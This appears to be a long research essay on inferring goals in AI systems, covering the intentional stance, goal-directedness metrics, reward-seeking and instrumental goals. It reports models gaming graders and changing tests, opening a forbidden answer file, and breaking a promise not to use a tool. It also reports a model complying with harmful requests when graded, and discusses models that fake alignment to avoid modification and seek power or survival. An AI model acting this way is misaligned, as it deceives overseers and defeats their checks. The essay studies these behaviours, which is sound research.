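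A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov to a pinball machine, because we know that the ball will end up at the bottom without knowing how it will bounce. The commenter's own reply is that the chances of each bounce are enough to show where the ball will end up, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his win. That is true if the chances are a weak player's guesses, because someone who picked moves at random according to them would lose to Mr G. But if we knew how likely Kasparov was to make each move in every position, we could calculate his chance of winning without mentioning that he wants to win. We don't know this, so part of the difference between Kasparov and the pinball machine lies in what we know about them.

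### Does a successful forecast explain anything?

Dennett's own examples show that a forecast can succeed without explaining much. In one, an electrician protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. This reasoning was useful for protecting the pump, although nobody thinks lightning wants anything.

Dennett wrote in 1971 that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes rationality, which psychologists need to explain. He predicted that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five. Martians would say the same, if we could talk to them, but the prediction doesn't explain how either group does the calculation. He compared intentional descriptions to a loan. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that the receiving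 part is clever enough to understand it, and repays the loan by showing how simpler parts could do the same work.

Many chess programs show why we can predict their moves by asking what would be best. Such a program scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the highest score. Suppose it captures an undefended knight. If the knight had been defended, the capture would have scored lower and the program would have played something else. If a programmer reversed the sign of the scores, the same program would give its pieces away. So the program does play a move because it is best, where "best" means best by the program's own scoring. Lightning has nothing like this scoring.

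In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a test of whether it helps to explain behaviour by wants when we don't know the mechanism. He considers an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them. A single mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does, so by this test we gain nothing by saying that it wants the room to be warm.

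By 1981 Dennett was making the bolder claim that any system we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He thought beliefs were objective but could be found only by adopting the stance. He imagined Martians who could predict human movements by physics alone. In Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says they would marvel that an ordinary human prediction came true after so many twists and branches in the paths they had charted. He says human affairs have patterns that persist despite such disturbances. If roadworks block one street, Yudkowsky's friend takes another and still reaches the airport. The Martians would foresee the arrival with or without the roadworks, but would not see what the two cases had in common.

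### An objective for every behaviour

If anything we can describe as pursuing a goal has one, then everything has one. Let *π(s)* be what a system does in situation *s*, and define an objective function

*R(s, a)* = 1 if *a* = *π(s)*, and 0 otherwise.

If the objective *R* rewards whatever the system does, the system never makes a mistake. A stone scores perfectly by lying still, and a driver who crashes on the way to the airport scores perfectly by crashing. Saying only that a system does what is best by *some* objective is consistent with any behaviour, and we can't write down *R* until we know what the system does. This is often called the triviality objection. It does not show that every claim about goals is empty, since "Kasparov wants to win" could turn out to be wrong.

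### A good player who wants to win and a bad one who wants to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a further difficulty while studying machines that learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, such a machine has to infer both a person's reward function *R*, which describes what they want, and their planner *p*, which turns what they want into behaviour. The machine observes only the behaviour, *p(R)*.

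Any reward function at all fits the behaviour, because the planner might ignore it. And for every planner *p* there is an opposite planner −*p*, which does with any goal what *p* would do with the reverse of that goal. Therefore

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p(R)*

Someone who wants to win at chess and always picks the best move for winning will play exactly like someone who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. We can't tell them apart by watching more games, because they would make the same move in every position. Many ambiguities about goals are easier to resolve. If a mouse might be after either the cheese or the warm spot beside it, we can move the cheese and see which one the mouse goes to.

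Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when two fit the facts, does not rule out an anti-rational player, even though one sounds far-fetched. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds only a few symbols, so the rational and anti-rational descriptions are about equally simple. The trivial objective, which gives 1 for whatever the person did, is among the simplest of all, because any planner and goal that together produce the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and the trivial description adds only a line or two to that.

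They also conjecture that a description we would accept of a real person is longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the description would have to account for the difference. They conclude that observers need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as nearly rational, and that observers cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

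The two descriptions may differ only in notation for a chess program, like maximising *f* and minimising −*f*, but they differ in substance for a person, because someone who is delighted to win is not secretly disappointed. The difference matters if we want to do what is good for her.

### The same goal with different beliefs

Even if we know a system's goal and assume it acts rationally, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A works for two patients in five and B for three in five, and the system has learned exactly how often each works in patients with and without good blood pressure.

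Now suppose all the patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything that happened in training. Under the first, treatment A will now work for one patient in five and treatment B for four in five. Under the second, A will work for four in five and B for two in five. If we don't know which model the system has learned, we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

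Bellot and his co-authors prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the new circumstances were common in training. Here good blood pressure was too rare in training to rule out either choice, and the system's expected advantage from B could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

### Agents and devices

One way to answer the triviality objection is to make goals compete with other explanations. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A "device" follows rules for responding to its inputs, and an "agent" picks actions that serve a goal, with some errors. A stone's fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from the goal of reaching the ground, because that goal would not explain the stone's parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The Go program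 AlphaGo included a network that could choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but describing it as an agent trying to win at Go takes one line.

They tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The two hypotheses started out equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gave

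*P*(agent) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ and *M*_d are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses give to the observed moves. The table shows the negative logarithm of each, so a lower number means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
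| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The roundabout path to the blue balloon favours one even more strongly, because a simple device would rarely reach it.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and agents that could change goals scored 30.3. So the path looked like the work of a device when the experimenters allowed only fixed-goal agents, but like the work of an agent when they allowed agents to change goals.

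This method avoids the trivial objective because it is not one of the four goals. It also excludes the anti-rational planner, because no agent singles out the worst move and none of the four goals is to stay away from a balloon. The agents may err at any rate, but an agent that errs is equally likely to make any of the wrong moves. Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need assumptions of this kind. Making the list of devices as broad as possible would not remove the need for assumptions, because a long enough program for a device can include a general planning routine and a goal. The agent description could then be shorter by at most about the length of that routine.

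### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between *n* actions, they suppose that a system with utility function *U* takes action *d* with probability

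*π*_β(*d*) = *e*^(*βU(d)*) / Σ *e*^(*βU(d′)*)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The number *β* says how reliably the system picks better actions. At zero it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. The score is

MEG = max over *β* of E[ln *π*_β(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting *β* is ln 2, which predicts that same rate. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two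 actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and his co-authors point out that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but we still could not tell whether the second one dislikes cheese or wants it and always chooses wrongly.

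They tested the measure on simulated agents in a grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as the agents' moves became more random. It also fell when the target area grew from one square to four, even though the agents still moved perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it.

To rule out the trivial objective, they score goals by results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not by actions. If actions counted as results, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the top score. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes would not be very informative. The investigator also has to think of the right result to measure, since a mouse that cares only about warmth may score close to zero for cheese.

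### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases where a goal is out of reach or impossible to miss. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one that wanders about. A stone that craves cheese would lie as still as any other stone. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole looks like one that doesn't.

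These cases are a weaker objection than they seem. If both moves lead to the same result, the formula predicts random movement whatever *β* is, so the score is zero. MacDermott's group treat the score as a measure of evidence, and zero is correct here. The cases do show that a score of zero doesn't prove that a system lacks a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that one could ease the problem by first measuring what a system can do, as Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, and then checking how much of that ability it uses for a given goal.

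They think the vagueness of goals is a deeper problem. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would buffalo cheese do, or legal ownership of the cheese? We can test some of these possibilities by changing what is in the grid, but there is always a more detailed goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. This limits how precisely we can state a goal, but Anna still wants tea even if neither she nor anyone else knows which brands she would refuse.

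In the next example, two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. A model with a single agent leaves out this reasoning. Models with several agents can include it, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable, and researchers have to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

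Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways, so a classifier trained on some of them may fail on others. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. If a mouse found cheese by looking for something yellow, nothing inside the mouse would represent cheese as such.

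To test this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both simple and more flexible probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The networks just sorted points into groups, and sorting correctly is a goal only in a weak sense. Raw weights are also hard to probe, because rearranging the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Most researchers who probe for information look at a network's activity as it handles an input, as Xu and Rivera did. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of probes they used.

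They propose that researchers watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents instead of trying to detect goals. They admit that people's uses of AI will change, so today's simulations may not match tomorrow's conditions. They also accept that goal scores can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, which makes their position milder than the title suggests. The investigator chooses which goal to test and which results to count, but after that, anyone who does the calculation gets the same score.

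### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this criticism and combine the two approaches. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

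They then put a key in some mazes, with no door for it to open. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who predicted its moves only by asking what would best serve the stated goal would not have expected it to go after the key.

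They also trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off. Across conditions, an average of about 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal sensibly but was mistaken about where things were. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the true map predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one.

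To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing a single layer at the probed places did not affect the model's moves. To affect them, the researchers had to replace every layer at once, either where the model reads the map or just before it answers. Even if the model uses the position of the goal square, that does not show that it is trying to reach the square, because a model that had to avoid the square would also need its position.

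## Explaining a trained AI system by its training objective

Researchers may be unable to tell a system's goal from its behaviour or its internal activity, but they usually know its training objective, the score its developers trained it on. People often use this objective to explain what the system does, for example by saying that a chess network castles early because that wins games.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its response to each input. Flint's square-root program adjusted a single number by a small fraction of a slope at each step, and training does much the same with up to billions of numbers. In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and a grader, usually another program, gives the attempt a score called the reward. The update then makes the network more likely to repeat attempts that scored above average and less likely to repeat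 the others. In the simplest version, the parameters *θ* change by

Δ*θ* = *η* (*r* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward, *b* is the average reward and *η* sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network controls a game character that goes left or right with equal probability. Going right scores 1 and going left scores 0, so the average score is 0.5. If the only parameter is the log-odds of going right and *η* is 1, a single attempt in either direction raises the chance of going right from 50 to about 56 per cent. The reward appears in the update formula, but the network never needs to receive it as an input.

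### Three meanings of "because it scores well"

Someone who says that a system does something because it scores well may be making any of three claims:

- the makers wanted this result and chose the score to get it;
- training reinforced similar behaviour in the past;
- the system represents the score or the result, and steers by it.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an example in which these claims are not all true. They trained an agent to play a game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to get past various obstacles to that end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a system that produces the right output for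 the wrong reason.

The designers wanted the agent to fetch the coin, but training had never rewarded it for turning back to get one. Training reinforced reaching the coin, but the coin did not guide the agent's behaviour. The agent may not have been pursuing any outcome, since a rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would have produced similar behaviour.

Over 100 levels with a coin at the end of each, an agent that always runs right and an agent that looks for the coin would both collect 100 coins, so their scores would not lead training to favour either. If the coin were somewhere else in 2 of those levels and the agent that runs right missed it both times, that agent would collect 98, and training would slightly favour the one that looks for the coin.

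*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a similar agent that had to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. The training objective was the same throughout, so it can't explain by itself why the agent behaved in three different ways.

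Training can also reinforce behaviour that a model's developers have forbidden. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports an experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, but told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to open the file almost every time.

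Finally, a system could aim for a high score and so do something that training never reinforced. Similarly, a student who has never sat a multiple-choice exam can still work out that guessing is a good idea when wrong answers lose no marks.

### Optimisers that training produces

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a strict account of steering in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for parameters that score well, whereas a bottle cap is not. If training finds a network that also searches in this way, there are two optimisers, and their objectives may differ. The coin agent would be such a network if it compared routes to the end of the level, but not if it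 just followed a rule for running and jumping.

Hubinger and colleagues' best argument that training will produce such networks is based on the variety of situations a system has to deal with. The system could store a separate response for each situation, or it could store an objective and a method for working out what serves it. The second design takes up less space and can handle new situations. As tasks become more varied, training that favours compact solutions should therefore favour search. They also worried that a system whose objective differed from the training objective might realise it was in training and score well to stop its developers from changing it.

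This argument makes learned search plausible, but it leaves open what the search will be for. People who expect its objective to differ from the training objective often point to evolution. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue in which Doomimir, a pessimist about AI, says that natural selection optimised human beings only for passing on their genes, yet nothing in our motives represents that aim. Simplicia, an optimist, answers that selection favoured mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease, and that people do want things like these. She adds that AI developers can supervise a system much more closely than evolution supervised us.

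Doomimir also mentions breeders who selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay fewer. The breeders failed because their selection rewarded bullying, and more careful scoring would help with that. The human example shows a different problem, because human beings evolved motives that differ from the measure by which selection favoured them. More careful scoring might not help with a system that scores perfectly while pursuing something else.

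### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not in general produce systems that mainly want reward. Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the processes that made it notice the rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped to produce the action. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes this as the view that reward "chisels" patterns into an AI that are suited to particular contexts.

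As Turner argues, a high-scoring network need not represent reward at all, because reward is used to update the network and need not appear in anything the network receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the widespread assumption that any goal can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. That assumption concerns how we can describe goals, so even if it is true, we can't infer from it what a particular network represents.

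Supporters of Turner's view sometimes point out that people don't simply pursue reward either. Many people who know that heroin would feel wonderful have no wish to try it. Critics answer that the human brain does much more than reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence about artificial neural networks.

Their stronger argument uses Turner's own mechanism. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about tests and graders, so the model may sometimes reason about what its grader will reward. If this reasoning leads to higher scores, training will strengthen it. Højmark and colleagues point out that such reasoning can help in almost any environment that has a grader. More training won't necessarily remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score well.

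Training may never produce a particular strategy, even if that strategy would score well. An agent that earns a moderate reward from a crude habit keeps strengthening that habit and may never try anything better. A commenter on *Models don't get reward* warns against picturing training as a random choice among all the networks that score well. Gradient steps are more likely to reach some of these networks than others, and in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour affects what it learns from next. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the tendencies a model has at the start of training can grow stronger.

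Redwood Research notes that rival theories of AI motivation rest on the same argument, that an AI with the proposed motive would behave in ways that score highly. We therefore can't use a high score to tell which theory is right. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is one of several similar motives that training might favour.

### How a trait spreads during training

Biologists describe the spread of traits with the Price equation, which researchers have begun to apply to AI training. In its simplest form, it gives the change in a trait's average level as

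Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* measures the trait, *w* is success in leaving copies, and a bar marks an average. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers contain a table. Answers with a table score 0.6 on average and the others score 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. If the next round contained answers of each kind in proportion to their total scores, the covariance would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, and the share with tables would rise by 0.024/0.54, to about 44 per cent. If no answer contained a table, the covariance would be zero, and tables could not spread however well they would have scored.

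The grader in this example may not reward tables themselves; perhaps the model just tends to use them when it has understood the question. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this possibility with a simple simulated learner that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the action. The experimenters also gave actions a trait that was correlated with quality but was not in the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

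Training can make a trait common even if the trait itself doesn't improve the score, just as *Tyrannosaurus* may have had small front legs because of growth elsewhere in its body. To show that a system does something *because* doing it scores well, we would have to change that behaviour, keep everything that usually accompanies it the same, and see whether the score changed.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions about a real training process. The model's developers measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much better it scored than the alternatives. They put these measurements into an equation from population genetics and fitted its one learning constant to a single run. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in reward was 0.79. Using the same constant, they could also predict whether a kind of misbehaviour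 would become more or less common under different reward functions. These predictions support claims about what training reinforces, but they don't show whether the model itself aims at reward, because the equation would apply equally to a model that does and one that doesn't.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

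Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread over 100 games. A trick that works in only one game can be practised in about 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all 10,000. With 1,000 games, each trick gets only about 10 attempts. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. A commenter points out that this depends on whether learning to reason about reward in one environment makes the model more likely to do so in others. If what the model learned in each game applied only to that game's grader, the general strategy would have no advantage.

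### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether models aim for what a grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to satisfy the users. The two behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what users want.

The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented style guides, news articles and other documents, because a model told the grader's preferences in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and an OpenAI leadership that wants double ones. For another copy, the documents reversed these preferences. They never described AI models following either preference, so the models had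 no examples to imitate. The researchers measured how much more often the models' code had single quotation marks when the documents described the grader as preferring them than when they described the leadership as preferring them.

The researchers set two parties against each other because an earlier version with only one party had failed. In that version, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

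They applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training, using three coding styles and 14 coding tests. On average, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less.

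Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of these documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. But it became much more honest when it read that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

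This is good evidence that the late model bases its choices on its estimate of what the grader will reward. Nobody had rewarded it for acting on the invented preferences, so past reinforcement of those particular choices can't explain them. Reinforcement may still explain the general tendency to follow the grader, as Turner's mechanism would allow. But the experiment can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. The experiment also covers only one training run and mostly short tasks.

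Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. The method usually identified the party they had trained a model to please, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by changing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

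Cheating does not prove that a model chooses its actions to get reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that a model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. A model that does reason about reward might behave well. One of their examples is harder to explain as a habit. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

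A model may also try to satisfy a grader only when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

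### Looking for plans inside a network

None of these experiments shows that a model searches through possible actions in the way Hubinger's definition requires. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for this kind of search in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, without being programmed to plan. The researchers could read from the network's internal activity which way it was going to push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, it took a different route. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before moving. This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its actions, but it isn't evidence that the network represents its reward.

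In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet chose a possible last word before starting the second line. When they suppressed one such word, "rabbit", inside the model, it ended the line with a different word. In this case, the outcome guiding the model was only a few words ahead.

Some evidence about graders also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easier to cheat in differently from those that are harder, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. The fall in reward makes this result less ambiguous than that of the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, because if the model had used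 the representation to avoid pleasing the grader, weakening it should have increased the reward.

*On the nature of purpose* (Ammann, 2021) describes a related dispute between Dennett and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg. Rosenberg thinks that natural selection explains purposes away, and asks how a reason could become a cause. On Ammann's account, Dennett replies that representing a purpose changes what people do, as when a parent tells a child to eat an apple every day because it is healthy. Researchers can test something like Dennett's reply by changing a representation inside a network and observing how the network behaves. Rosenberg could still say that the cause is a pattern of electrical activity and that calling it a purpose adds nothing. But from the description "it is heading for that square" we can tell which patterns to change and what will happen if we do, which is difficult to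 learn from a list of voltages.

### Must an AI system want what its goal requires?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to pursue instrumental goals, such as resources, power and their own survival, because these are useful for many ends. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains these goals with two of Aristotle's ideas and concludes that people should manage them because nobody can eliminate them.

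Fourie regards an AI system as an artefact, like Aristotle's bed, with no purpose of its own. Its ends come from its training, its developers and its users, and these may conflict. Once a system has an end, hypothetical necessity applies, just as a saw must be made of iron if it is to cut. A system carrying out a long project with scarce resources may need to acquire more of them, even if nobody told it to. Other instrumental goals arise by accident, like a creditor's chance meeting with his debtor. For example, a user's request may combine with a quirk of the training data in a way that nobody intended.

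Fourie is right that an unwanted aim need not be a malfunction. Peeking at the answers was an effective way to get the reward that Goodfire's models were trained on. But the argument from hypothetical necessity doesn't show that a system will seek whatever its end requires. A saw requires iron but doesn't seek it. A delivery robot requires a charged battery, but its owner can plug it in every night. The robot will look for sockets only if training has reinforced that behaviour, or if the robot represents its task and works out that it needs power. And if it resembles the coin agent, it may not be pursuing the end its makers gave it, so we can't use the requirements of that end to predict what it will seek.

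Many instrumental goals are also useful without being necessary, like the parts that Aristotle thought animals have only because having them is better. More computing power would help with most projects, but few need an unlimited supply.

Whether a resource is worth acquiring depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a system earns £100 a day and could double that by acquiring a second machine, but would earn nothing for the three days this takes. Over 30 days it would earn £5,400 with the second machine and £3,000 without. Over 5 days it would earn £400 with it and £500 without, so a system that aims to earn as much as possible over 5 days has no reason to acquire the machine. Fourie recommends shorter planning horizons for this reason, but that advice weakens the claim that nobody can eliminate instrumental goals, because shortening the horizon can remove any instrumental goal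 that depends on a long one.

Fourie could fairly answer that changing the horizon is a form of management. Management is the only option when people want the long project itself. Nobody can run a factory for a year without electricity, but people can decide who controls the supply.

The argument about accidents is weaker. Fourie says nobody can foresee every way a complex system will interact with its surroundings, and contrasts instrumental goals with software bugs, which programmers can remove. But many bugs also come from combinations nobody foresaw, and programmers fix the ones they find without being sure they have found them all. The limits of foresight are a reason to monitor AI systems after release, but they don't show that a known instrumental goal can't be removed.

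Goodfire's experiment is a small test of this. According to Booth, the company also used signals from inside its models to reward them for reaching answers in the right way, which sharply reduced cheating. The models were about one three-hundredth the size of the largest systems, so the method may not work as well on those. A simpler remedy in this case would have been to delete the answer file, which would have prevented the models from reading it regardless of what they had learned in training.
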